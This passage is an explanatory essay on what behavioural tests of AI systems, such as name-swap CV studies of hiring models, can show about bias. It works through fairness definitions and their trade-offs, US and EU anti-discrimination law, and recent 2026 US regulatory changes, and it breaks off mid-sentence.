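# What behavioural evaluations of AI systems can establish about bias and legal compliance

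## Four conclusions people draw from a test result

In a behavioural evaluation of an AI system, the evaluator chooses or collects inputs, records the outputs and looks for a pattern, without examining how the software works inside. Employers, software companies, regulators and academics use such tests to look for discrimination, partly because outsiders can often query a commercial system but can rarely inspect it.

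Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 CVs and gives each one to a hiring model twice, once under a name common among white Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans. Nothing else changes. The model shortlists 520 of the CVs under the first set of names and 500 of the same CVs under the second, so 52% against 50%. The example is fictional, though a real experiment described below comes close to it. People might report the result in any of four ways:

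1. In this test, the model's outputs differed between the two sets of names.
2. The system favours white applicants when employers use it.
3. The system is unfair.
4. The system is unlawful.

Only claim 1 describes what the evaluator saw. The others may well be true, but running more CVs through the same test would not establish them. Claim 2 requires a reason to think that real use resembles the test (generalisation). Claim 3 requires a standard of fairness, and claim 4 requires the elements of a particular law and the facts of a particular deployment. Neither claim 3 nor claim 4 establishes the other, because a practice can be illegal yet meet someone's standard of fairness, and many unfair practices are legal.

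In claim 1, race is a *protected characteristic*, a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, like sex, age and disability. The two-point gap is a *disparity*, a measured difference between groups, and calling it that makes no judgement about its cause or lawfulness. Even establishing the cause takes some work, because a model that answers with some randomness might produce 20 extra shortlistings by chance. Statistical methods for matched pairs are designed to deal with this possibility.

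### From the test to the system in use

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran nearly this experiment on fourteen large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots). For each model, they built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for the name, and attached them to real US job postings. They told the model to act as an HR manager and say "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, said "yes" to only the white-coded name in 953 pairs and to only the Black-coded name in 443. In the rest, both candidates got the same answer. The gap is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

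On this test, only one model in fourteen discriminated against Black applicants, so the result does not support the natural conclusion that LLMs in general do. No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white-coded names. Several leaned towards Black-coded names, most strongly Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which favoured them by 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no significant gap.

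Even an employer that uses GPT-3.5-turbo runs it as part of a larger system. A *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and a *system* is the model together with everything else that affects the result, including the instructions, the settings, the connected software and the recruiter who reads the shortlist. Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt, turned off randomness, required a one-word answer and gave the model only the firm, job title, location and date of each posting. An employer might instead supply the full job description, ask for a score out of ten and send the top twenty candidates to a recruiter. Under those conditions, the gap could shrink, grow or change sign.

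In practice, the direction of a measured bias can depend on the test format. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on the same ten models and found that, for gender bias, tests forcing a decision mostly favoured women, while freely written text stayed closer to the male stereotype. A finding that a model is biased therefore partly reflects the test used.

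Statistics can also help much more with generalising a result to similar cases than to different conditions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the evaluator has seen only a sample of that universe, so two models can differ clearly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. The same reasoning applies to a gap between groups. If 1,000 CVs are a reasonable sample of CVs of the same kind, standard methods can extend a result from that sample to the rest. These methods can't establish whether the result holds for a different prompt, a different occupation or a recruiter who overrules the model,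 because judging that requires knowledge of how the system is used.

Usually that somebody is the *deployer*, the organisation that applies the system to people, rather than the *developer*, which builds it, though one company can be both. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, use "provider" for whoever makes a general-purpose model available to others, and argue that fairness emerges through deployment and use, so no one can assess it from the model alone. They also sort evaluations by who runs them and on what data, which helps to distinguish benchmarks from audits. A *benchmark* is a set of test items that anyone can run on many models; in their scheme, it uses synthetic data and the organisation's own staff run it. In general, an *audit* examines a particular system against stated criteria; in their scheme,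 a compliance audit uses natural data and an outsider conducts it. Gao and colleagues call their study an audit although it included no employer's system, so a study's title doesn't reliably show which kind it is.

### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

The CV example concerns *allocation*, meaning who gets the interview, the loan or the flat. *Representation* concerns how a system portrays people, for instance when it writes warm reference letters for women and letters about ability for men. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes stereotyping, denigration and misrecognition as representational harms, and adds a third category, quality of service, for systems that work worse for some groups of users. One example is speech recognition that makes more mistakes with African American Vernacular English.

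A claim of representational harm needs a premise beyond the test result. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a system does with words from the effect those words have, and locates the harm in the effect. An evaluator who collects a thousand stereotyped letters has recorded only what the system did. To conclude that the letters cause harm, the evaluator also needs some account of who reads them and what happens next.

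A model's output can feed into a decision about who gets an opportunity, such as a job interview. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) took 250 synthetic CVs, put white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names on each, and had five small LLMs summarise them. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of overlap with a reference text. The scores were within 0.02 of each other across the groups, which many evaluators would report as fair. They then gave the summaries to another LLM playing a hiring manager. When it used summaries by Llama-2-7B, the model with the best ROUGE score, the simulated manager interviewed white candidates at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates with identical CVs. Most of the gap went away when Llama-2-7B wrote its summaries without seeing the names, so the summaries were probably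 the main source. The manager was simulated, the models were small even by 2024 standards, and Zollo and colleagues do not present the figure as an estimate for real hiring. But differences in summaries could plausibly lead to unequal decisions in this way, and comparing ROUGE scores did not reveal the problem.

### What "fair" can mean

Claim 3 needs a standard, and there are several on offer. Imagine that some applicants are qualified for a job and some are not, and that the truth comes out later. Here are three common definitions of a fair shortlist:

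- **Equal selection rates.** The system shortlists the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates.** Among qualified people, the system wrongly rejects the same share of each group; among unqualified people, it wrongly shortlists the same share of each group.
- **Calibration.** A score means the same thing whoever receives it. Of the people to whom the system gives an 80% chance of being qualified, 80% are, in each group.

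A yes/no shortlist has no scores to calibrate, so the closest condition to calibration is *predictive parity*, which means that the same share of shortlisted people in each group turn out to be qualified.

All three seem like things a fair system should do. Problems arise when the *base rate*, here the share of applicants who are qualified, differs between groups. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in group A and 20 in group B. The system shortlists 40 of A's qualified applicants and 10 of its unqualified ones. How should it treat group B?

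| | Shortlisted | Qualified applicants shortlisted | Unqualified applicants shortlisted | Qualified share of shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 of 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 80% |
| Group B, equal selection rates | 50 of 100 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 40% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 32 of 100 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 50% |
| Group B, predictive parity | 20 of 100 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 80% |

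Each row for group B matches group A on the chosen definition and fails the other two. Cleverer engineering will not find a row that matches on everything, and the reason is short. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for the qualified share of the shortlist, FNR for the share of qualified people whom the system rejects, and FPR for the share of unqualified people whom it shortlists. In a group of *N* people, the shortlist contains *Np*(1 − FNR) qualified people and *N*(1 − *p*)FPR unqualified ones. The ratio of unqualified to qualified people on the shortlist is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives the equation in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

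$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their FPRs must differ. In the table, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which is why group B's FPR in the last row is 5%, compared with 20% for group A.

There are exceptions. A perfect system would shortlist the 50 qualified people in A and the 20 in B. It would make no errors in either group, and everyone on the shortlist would be qualified, but the selection rates would still be 50% and 20%. If the base rates are equal, all three definitions can hold together. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. A score can be calibrated in each group, have the same average for qualified people in both groups, and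 have the same average for unqualified people in both groups only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. It can come close to meeting all of these conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

People sometimes take this further than it goes. As *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out, the conflict arises when both conditions apply to the same object. A calibrated score can still feed yes/no decisions with equal error rates, for example if the deployer sets a different cutoff for each group. (That has legal problems of its own.)

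The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova gives reoffending rates of 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants in the Florida records that ProPublica used. With those base rates and equal PPVs, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, even if the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups. The two sides disagreed about which definition should count, and further analysis of the same records could not have settled that.

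The fictional CV test avoids this conflict. Every CV appears under both sets of names, so the two groups are equally qualified and equal selection rates are the obvious standard. Gao and colleagues apply a similar standard when they conclude that a screener which systematically favours either group "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment". Most readers would probably accept that premise, but it is still an assumption, and it covers only identical CVs with different names. A model that ignored names would satisfy it and could still shortlist 50% of one group's real applicants and 20% of the other's. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and whether this gap is unfair depends on which column of the table one cares about.

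### From a gap to a breach of law

Legal terms such as "adverse impact" and "business necessity" often do not correspond exactly to technical metrics, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). The usual attempt to measure adverse impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For selection rates of 50% and 52%, the ratio is 0.96, above the 0.80 that US employment guidelines use as a warning line. In *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell (2026) treats 0.80 as "a benchmark, not a legal determination" and notes that EU and Spanish law have no equivalent number.

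A ratio of 0.96 does not show that the system is lawful either. The warning line is for disparate impact, which concerns neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects. A result that changes when only the name changes looks more like disparate treatment, meaning worse treatment because of the characteristic itself. But a claim of unlawfulness needs an employer, an applicant and a lost job, and the fictional test had none of these.

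### Errors in both directions

Overclaiming is easiest to recognise when the claim is unfavourable. For example, an employer that uses GPT-5.4-mini could fairly object if a journalist cited the GPT-3.5-turbo result against it.

The opposite error, concluding from a clean result that a tool is unbiased, gets less attention and may be more common, since vendors have an incentive to make it. Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games, once pooled its data on all applicants across all employers and positions and found no disparities large enough to attract legal scrutiny. According to Fortune (2026), a Stanford-led team has since challenged that conclusion, accepting the company's arithmetic but objecting that it had asked the wrong question. A tool that disadvantages women at one employer and men at another can show no disparity when the data are pooled.

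In the Barcelona audit, Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, and found overall outcomes for men and women statistically indistinguishable. But in mid-salary jobs, the impact ratio at the shortlisting stage was 0.786 for women and 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55. Anyone who looked only at the overall figure would have concluded that the process was not biased between men and women. Blaming the software would also have been unjustified, because human analysts chose the search terms and picked the shortlists, and the agency had no access to the platform's matching logic.

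Understating what a result shows also does harm. Across 1,396 pairs, when the name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's answer, the change helped the white-coded candidate more than twice as often as the Black-coded one. A vendor could correctly say that this was only a laboratory test, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference, and anyone still running the model would have good reason to test their own system. If a two-percentage-point gap carried over into use, an employer with 50,000 applicants in each name group would shortlist 1,000 fewer people from one group.

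Bias tests can provide evidence that bias is present even when they disagree about which models are more biased. Guey and colleagues found that their ten instruments agreed on how to rank ten models no more than chance would predict, but eight of the instruments detected occupational gender bias, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The disagreement undermines the claim that one model is less biased than another, but it does not justify ignoring bias tests altogether, as a sceptic might conclude.

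## What the law requires before it finds discrimination

Someone who sues over a rejected job application has to prove several facts, called *elements*. The claim usually fails if any one of them is missing. A bias test can help a great deal with some elements but hardly at all with others. In the United States, the elements come mainly from Supreme Court decisions and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In the European Union, they come from directives, which member states turn into national law, and from decisions of the EU Court of Justice.

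The kind of test matters. A *matched-input test*, like the fictional CV test, uses inputs that are identical except for a signal of a protected characteristic. An *outcome analysis* compares the results for real people in different groups.

| Claim | Element | Who proves it | What a test of outputs can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | An adverse decision | Claimant | Nothing, if the applicants are invented |
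| | "Because of" a protected characteristic | Claimant | Support it strongly if the evaluator reruns the claimant's own application; otherwise suggest it |
| | Intent | Claimant | Suggest it, mainly if the employer knew the result |
| US disparate impact | A particular practice that causes a disparity | Claimant | Support it, using real applications |
| | The practice is job-related and a business necessity | Employer | Very little without data on job performance |
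| | A less discriminatory alternative | Claimant | Show the smaller disparity, but not that the alternative meets the employer's needs |
| EU direct discrimination | Worse treatment than a comparable person, on a protected ground | Claimant raises a presumption; employer rebuts it | Support the presumption strongly, using matched inputs |
| EU indirect discrimination | A neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage | Claimant raises a presumption; employer rebuts it | Support the presumption, using real applications |
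| | Objective justification | Employer | Very little |

### Disparate treatment and the words "because of"

Title VII bars employers from refusing to hire someone "because of" race or another protected characteristic. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the way to apply those words is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which is close to what a matched-input test does.

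But a lawsuit concerns one person's rejection. Suppose that in the fictional test, 35 of the 1,000 CVs succeeded only with the white-coded name and 15 only with the Black-coded one. The model rejected 500 CVs with Black-coded names, and 35 of those, or 7%, would have succeeded with the white-coded name. A rejected Black applicant with only this result could show that the model sometimes discriminates, but would be far from showing that it probably discriminated against him.

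Rerunning the applicant's own CV under a different name gives much better evidence. The evaluator needs the model version, instructions and settings that the employer used at the time, which a claimant can usually get only through the courts. If the model's output is partly random, the evaluator also needs to run each version of the CV many times. If the model rejects the CV in 40 of 100 runs under the applicant's name and in 10 of 100 under the other, the name accounts for at least 30 of every 40 rejections. A court could then reasonably find that the applicant would not have been rejected under the other name.

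Since 1991, Title VII has also let claimants meet an easier test by showing that race was "a motivating factor", even if other factors mattered too. An employer that would have rejected the applicant anyway is then still liable but avoids damages. Scores can help show that race counted against an applicant even when it didn't change the decision. If the cutoff is 75, and an applicant gets 71 under a white-coded name and 66 under his own, his name lowered his score, although he would have been rejected under either name.

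Evidence of the adverse decision has to come from the employer's records. The harm from that decision can be fairly small, because in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) the Supreme Court required only "some harm" to the terms or conditions of someone's employment. But a low score that no recruiter saw or acted on would probably not be enough.

Disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, and it is unclear whose intent counts when software makes the choice. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists several candidates, including the people whose past decisions became training data, the developers, and the users. An employer might plausibly argue that it bought the tool in good faith and did not know that it penalised Black-coded names. But an employer with a written rule deducting five points for such names could not plead good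 motives. The Supreme Court held in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991) that a lack of malice does not make an openly discriminatory policy neutral. Courts have not settled whether the same applies to a rule that a model learned without anyone at the company knowing.

A test result is much stronger evidence of intent if the employer saw it and kept using the system. The Harvard chapter points out that, under the Constitution, knowing about unequal effects does not amount to intending them. A name-swap result is different because it shows unequal treatment of applications that are identical except for the name.

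### Disparate impact, step by step

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and neither had much to do with the work. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. Congress wrote liability without intent into Title VII in 1991. The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, and the employer then has to justify the practice. Even if the employer does, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

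Title VII generally requires a claimant to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity. Suppose an employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and interviews 250 men and 175 women. The AI screen may have passed 500 men and 350 women, and recruiters then interviewed half of each group. Or the screen may have passed 500 of each, and recruiters then chose 250 men and 175 women. The claimant would need to challenge the screen in the first case and the recruiters' choices in the second. An evaluator with the recorded applications can rerun the screen to find out which happened. If the steps can't be separated, Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice.

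Candidates can challenge a discriminatory step in a selection process even when the overall results look fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates passed a written exam for promotion, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed the Black candidates who had failed the exam to sue over it. An audit that reports only final hiring rates could therefore miss a valid claim.

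Some claims based on quite large disparities have failed because the claimants did not prove causation. *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) concerned tax credits for low-income housing. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The Supreme Court accepted that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but called for a "robust causality requirement" to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. The claimants lost when the case returned to the trial court, partly because they had not identified a specific policy that produced the gap.

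This requirement is easier to meet for an AI screen, because an evaluator can run the same applications with and without the screen. A name-swap test is unsuitable here because a model that ignores names can still reject more women, for instance by penalising career breaks. Disparate-impact law exists to address such practices.

The employer's defence depends mainly on job-relatedness, which means that people with high scores do the job better. A system's outputs provide almost no evidence of this. Showing it takes an analysis of the job and usually some record of how the people hired have performed. A behavioural test can't establish the defence, though it can weaken it, for instance by finding that the score changes when only the applicant's postcode changes. According to the Harvard chapter, some scholars worry that this step is too easy for AI systems to pass, since an employer can often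 say that it built the system to optimise for something the business needs.

An evaluator can test whether an alternative screen would reduce the disparity. Suppose the current screen passes 500 men and 350 women, and a version that ignores career breaks passes 480 and 430. The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.90. But showing that the second version picks equally good employees at a similar cost again requires evidence about the job.

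Some alternatives are themselves illegal. Title VII bans using different cutoffs for different races or sexes on employment tests, which rules out the simplest way to equalise error rates from one calibrated score. Discarding results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court found that New Haven had discriminated against white candidates by throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam on which they had done better. An employer that discards results because of race needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise face disparate-impact liability. The Court left more room for changing a test before anyone takes it, which is a good reason to evaluate a screen before using it on real applicants.

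### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the federal executive on legal questions, challenged much of this framework. In an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, it declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. These are the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the 0.80 warning line.

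The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the problem New Haven faced. Nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its decisions to produce acceptable racial numbers. The Office argues that this is itself discrimination, and that the government may not pressure private companies into doing what the Constitution forbids the government to do directly. It therefore reads Title VII as allowing disparate-impact liability only where a disparity indicates that intentional discrimination is likely. The Office borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

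In practice, the Office would change each step of the claim:

- **Causation.** Claimants must show, from their first filing onwards, that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity.
- **Business necessity.** The practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.
- **Alternatives.** Claimants must prove that another practice would have less impact and work equally well, taking cost into account. If the point is reasonably debatable, they lose.

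Employers might welcome this because, by the Office's count, they must document between 19 and 34 "essential" items for a validation study under the Guidelines, depending on the type of study. The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), praised the opinion as clearing the way for "a true meritocracy". The incentive problem is also real. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Inclusive Communities* that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could push defendants towards quotas.

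Critics reply that the law already has safeguards. The National Women's Law Center (2026) stresses in a guide to the opinion that a disparity alone has never been enough to prove discrimination, because an employer can always defend a practice that predicts good work. It also objects to the Office's reliance on *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, a 1989 decision that made these claims harder to prove and that Congress partly overrode in 1991.

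The critics seem to have the stronger argument on the text of the statute. When the Office quotes the step on alternatives, it inserts in square brackets the words "equally effective", which Congress did not use. Congress also tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office can answer that the *Wards Cove* passage it cites repeats a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined that part of the 1988 opinion. "Convenient, or helpful" is also looser than *Wards Cove* itself, which required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way". The Office's constitutional argument is stronger than its textual one, and the present Supreme Court may well be receptive to it. Some lawyers told Bloomberg Government that they see the Office's opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to revisit *Griggs*.

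The two readings would treat an unvalidated AI screen differently. Suppose the screen passes 50% of men and 35% of women, and nobody has checked whether its scores predict job performance. Under the Guidelines, the employer would have to show that they do. Under the Office's reading, the employer would probably argue that an AI score is a selection procedure like an aptitude test and is therefore presumed to be job-related, and the applicant would have to show that it was arbitrary.

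For now, courts do not have to accept that argument. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, although other executive agencies have followed it. It does not amend Title VII, and rejected applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims in federal court. The Office also did not address age discrimination, because it falls under a separate statute and raises different constitutional questions. The best-known lawsuit over an AI hiring tool, *Mobley v. Workday*, includes an age claim.

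### What federal agencies and states now enforce

Federal enforcement had been shrinking for a year before the opinion. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the EEOC stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact on 30 September 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. By October 2026 the agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

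Evidence of discrimination may also become harder to find. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports helped the agency decide where to look for discrimination, although they could not replace an outcome analysis because they cover employees, not applicants.

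The retreat matters more in credit than in housing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims, so claimants have lost their clearest support. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate-impact claims but kept its power to pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

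*Inclusive Communities* settled that housing law allows disparate-impact claims, regardless of what the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) does. HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its rules for analysing these claims, and Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* described the proposal as still pending after the August announcement. If HUD deletes the rules, courts will decide how to test a claim without HUD's framework, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

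Several states have taken the opposite approach. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, which fourteen state attorneys general published in September 2026, treats disparate-impact liability as constitutional and enforceable. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, covering areas including employment, housing and lending.

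State laws on AI differ in how much an output test can prove:

- **California.** Employment regulations in force since October 2025 make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. The quality, scope and recency of the testing count, and so does what the employer did about the results.
- **Illinois.** Since January 2026 an employer may not use AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate. Intent is not part of the test. The same law forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.
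- **Colorado.** The state's 2024 AI act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, which turns attention to what the organisation did as well as what the system produced. In April 2026 its start date stood at 30 June 2026, after one postponement. With the law's timetable so unstable, anyone planning an evaluation around it should check the current text.
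- **Texas.** The state's AI act prohibits intentional discrimination, and under it a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to show intent.

Employers in Texas and Illinois could commission the same evaluation of the same screen and reasonably reach different conclusions about their legal risk. Lawyers and economists who advise companies mostly recommend that they keep testing. One lawyer told Bloomberg Government that many employment decisions made now are unlikely to reach litigation before President Trump's term ends, and that the next administration may have different priorities.

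### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law has a similar pair of claims, with some differences that favour the claimant. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation, on grounds such as ethnic origin or sex. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, and the employer can justify the treatment only in age cases and under a few narrow exceptions. A name-swap result is therefore more useful to a claimant in the EU than in the United States, because the claimant can mostly avoid the difficult argument about attributing intent to software or its owner.

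Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a "particular disadvantage" and lacks an objective justification. EU law sets no numerical threshold for this disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a two-year employment condition for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court of Justice thought that this gap did not, on its face, look considerable, but said that a smaller one might be enough if it persisted over a long period.

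*CHEZ* (2015) shows how direct and indirect discrimination relate. A Bulgarian electricity company normally put its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it hung them at six or seven metres, where residents could not read them, citing tampering. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained, and the Court held that the law protected her too. The practice was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the residents' ethnicity, and could be indirect discrimination if it had not. The company's remarks that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering, and its failure to produce evidence of the tampering, suggested that it had. The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges.

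If an AI system marks down job applicants with addresses in a Roma district, a matched-input test can precisely measure the effect of changing the address. But the size of the effect doesn't show whether the model uses the address as a stand-in for ethnicity or as information about, say, commuting time. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that more algorithmic bias is direct discrimination than lawyers tend to assume, particularly where a model relies on a feature inseparable from the protected characteristic. If courts accept this, employers will no longer be able to justify some practices that they now expect to defend as indirect discrimination.

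Under EU law, an employer can justify an indirectly discriminatory practice only by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. A practice isn't necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. The Court added in *CHEZ* that even if nothing else would stop people tampering with electricity meters, mounting them seven metres high might still place too great a burden on residents. A US employer generally wins if the claimant can't find an alternative, but an EU employer might still lose. Weighing the burden requires knowledge of people's lives that no record of a model's outputs contains.

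The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. An EU claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that there was no discrimination. In a US disparate-treatment case, the burden of persuading the court stays with the claimant throughout. So an EU claimant can use a test result without explaining how the model works, if the result is strong enough to raise the presumption.

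The main obstacle for claimants is often getting access to the system. Galina Meister faced a similar obstacle before AI hiring existed. Born in Russia and working in Germany, she applied twice for a software developer's job, received no interview either time, and asked who had been hired. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could count an employer's refusal to disclose anything among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. An older case, *Danfoss* (1989), helps claimants more. If a pay system is totally opaque and women's average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. This reasoning seems to extend naturally to an AI screening tool that the employer cannot explain, though a judge would have to agree that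 the two cases are alike.

### Whether a test can automate the legal judgement

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, a 2021 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, argues that EU law doesn't let developers automate the test for discrimination by picking a metric, setting a threshold and blocking any model that fails. Its review of the case law found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what counts as a disadvantage, how large the disadvantage must be and what evidence is enough. Some judgments rely on statistics, and others on common sense about who a rule is likely to hurt. On this view, the vagueness is partly deliberate because it lets courts respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw, whereas a fixed threshold would leave those decisions to engineers instead of judges.

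The law's flexibility may do little to help a company that must soon decide whether to release a model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledge a version of this problem. They also point out that judicial intuition works poorly for AI, because a model can disadvantage people through combinations of features that neither the victims nor a judge would suspect. They propose using a standard statistic as first evidence and leaving its interpretation to the court.

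The statistic they propose is *conditional demographic disparity*. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, within categories that might legitimately explain the difference. Suppose an employer fills two kinds of job:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Women among rejected | Women among hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20% | 20% |
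| Support | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80% | 80% |
| Both together | 220 of 500 (44%) | 130 of 500 (26%) | 57% | 37% |

Overall, women make up 57% of the rejected applicants and 37% of those hired, a disparity of 20 percentage points. Within each kind of job, the disparity is zero. If women simply applied more often for the support jobs, which were harder to get, zero is probably the fairer description of how the employer chose. If the employer's software had steered women towards those jobs, comparing applicants only within each kind of job would hide the discrimination. A computer can calculate both figures, but choosing between them requires finding out how the women came to apply for support jobs and deciding whether that counts as a legitimate explanation.

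## Choosing what to measure

Someone has to decide what "bias" means before an evaluator can choose a statistic. Suppose a letting agency asks whether its chatbot is biased against people with foreign-sounding names. An evaluator sends it 200 enquiries under local names and the same 200 under foreign-sounding ones. The chatbot replies politely to every enquiry and offers viewings to 60% of each group, but it explains the fees in 90% of its replies to local names and 70% of its replies to foreign-sounding ones. The disparity is zero for politeness and viewings and 20 percentage points for fee information, and the evaluator could publish any of the three as the chatbot's "bias score".

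It helps to decide first which harm, affected group, decision and comparison to study. For a letting agency's chatbot, the harm might be losing a flat or being surprised by the fees. The evaluator may need to split the group, because the chatbot could treat Polish and Nigerian names differently. The decision could be the chatbot's offer of a viewing or the agency's later choice of tenant. The evaluator could compare identical enquiries under different names, or real enquirers with similar incomes.

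The comparison usually causes the most argument. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, divide unfairness into a harm or benefit *b*, morally arbitrary traits *s* that should not affect it, and "morally decisive" factors *d* that may. A system *h* is fair if, for every value of *d* and any two groups *s* and *s′*,
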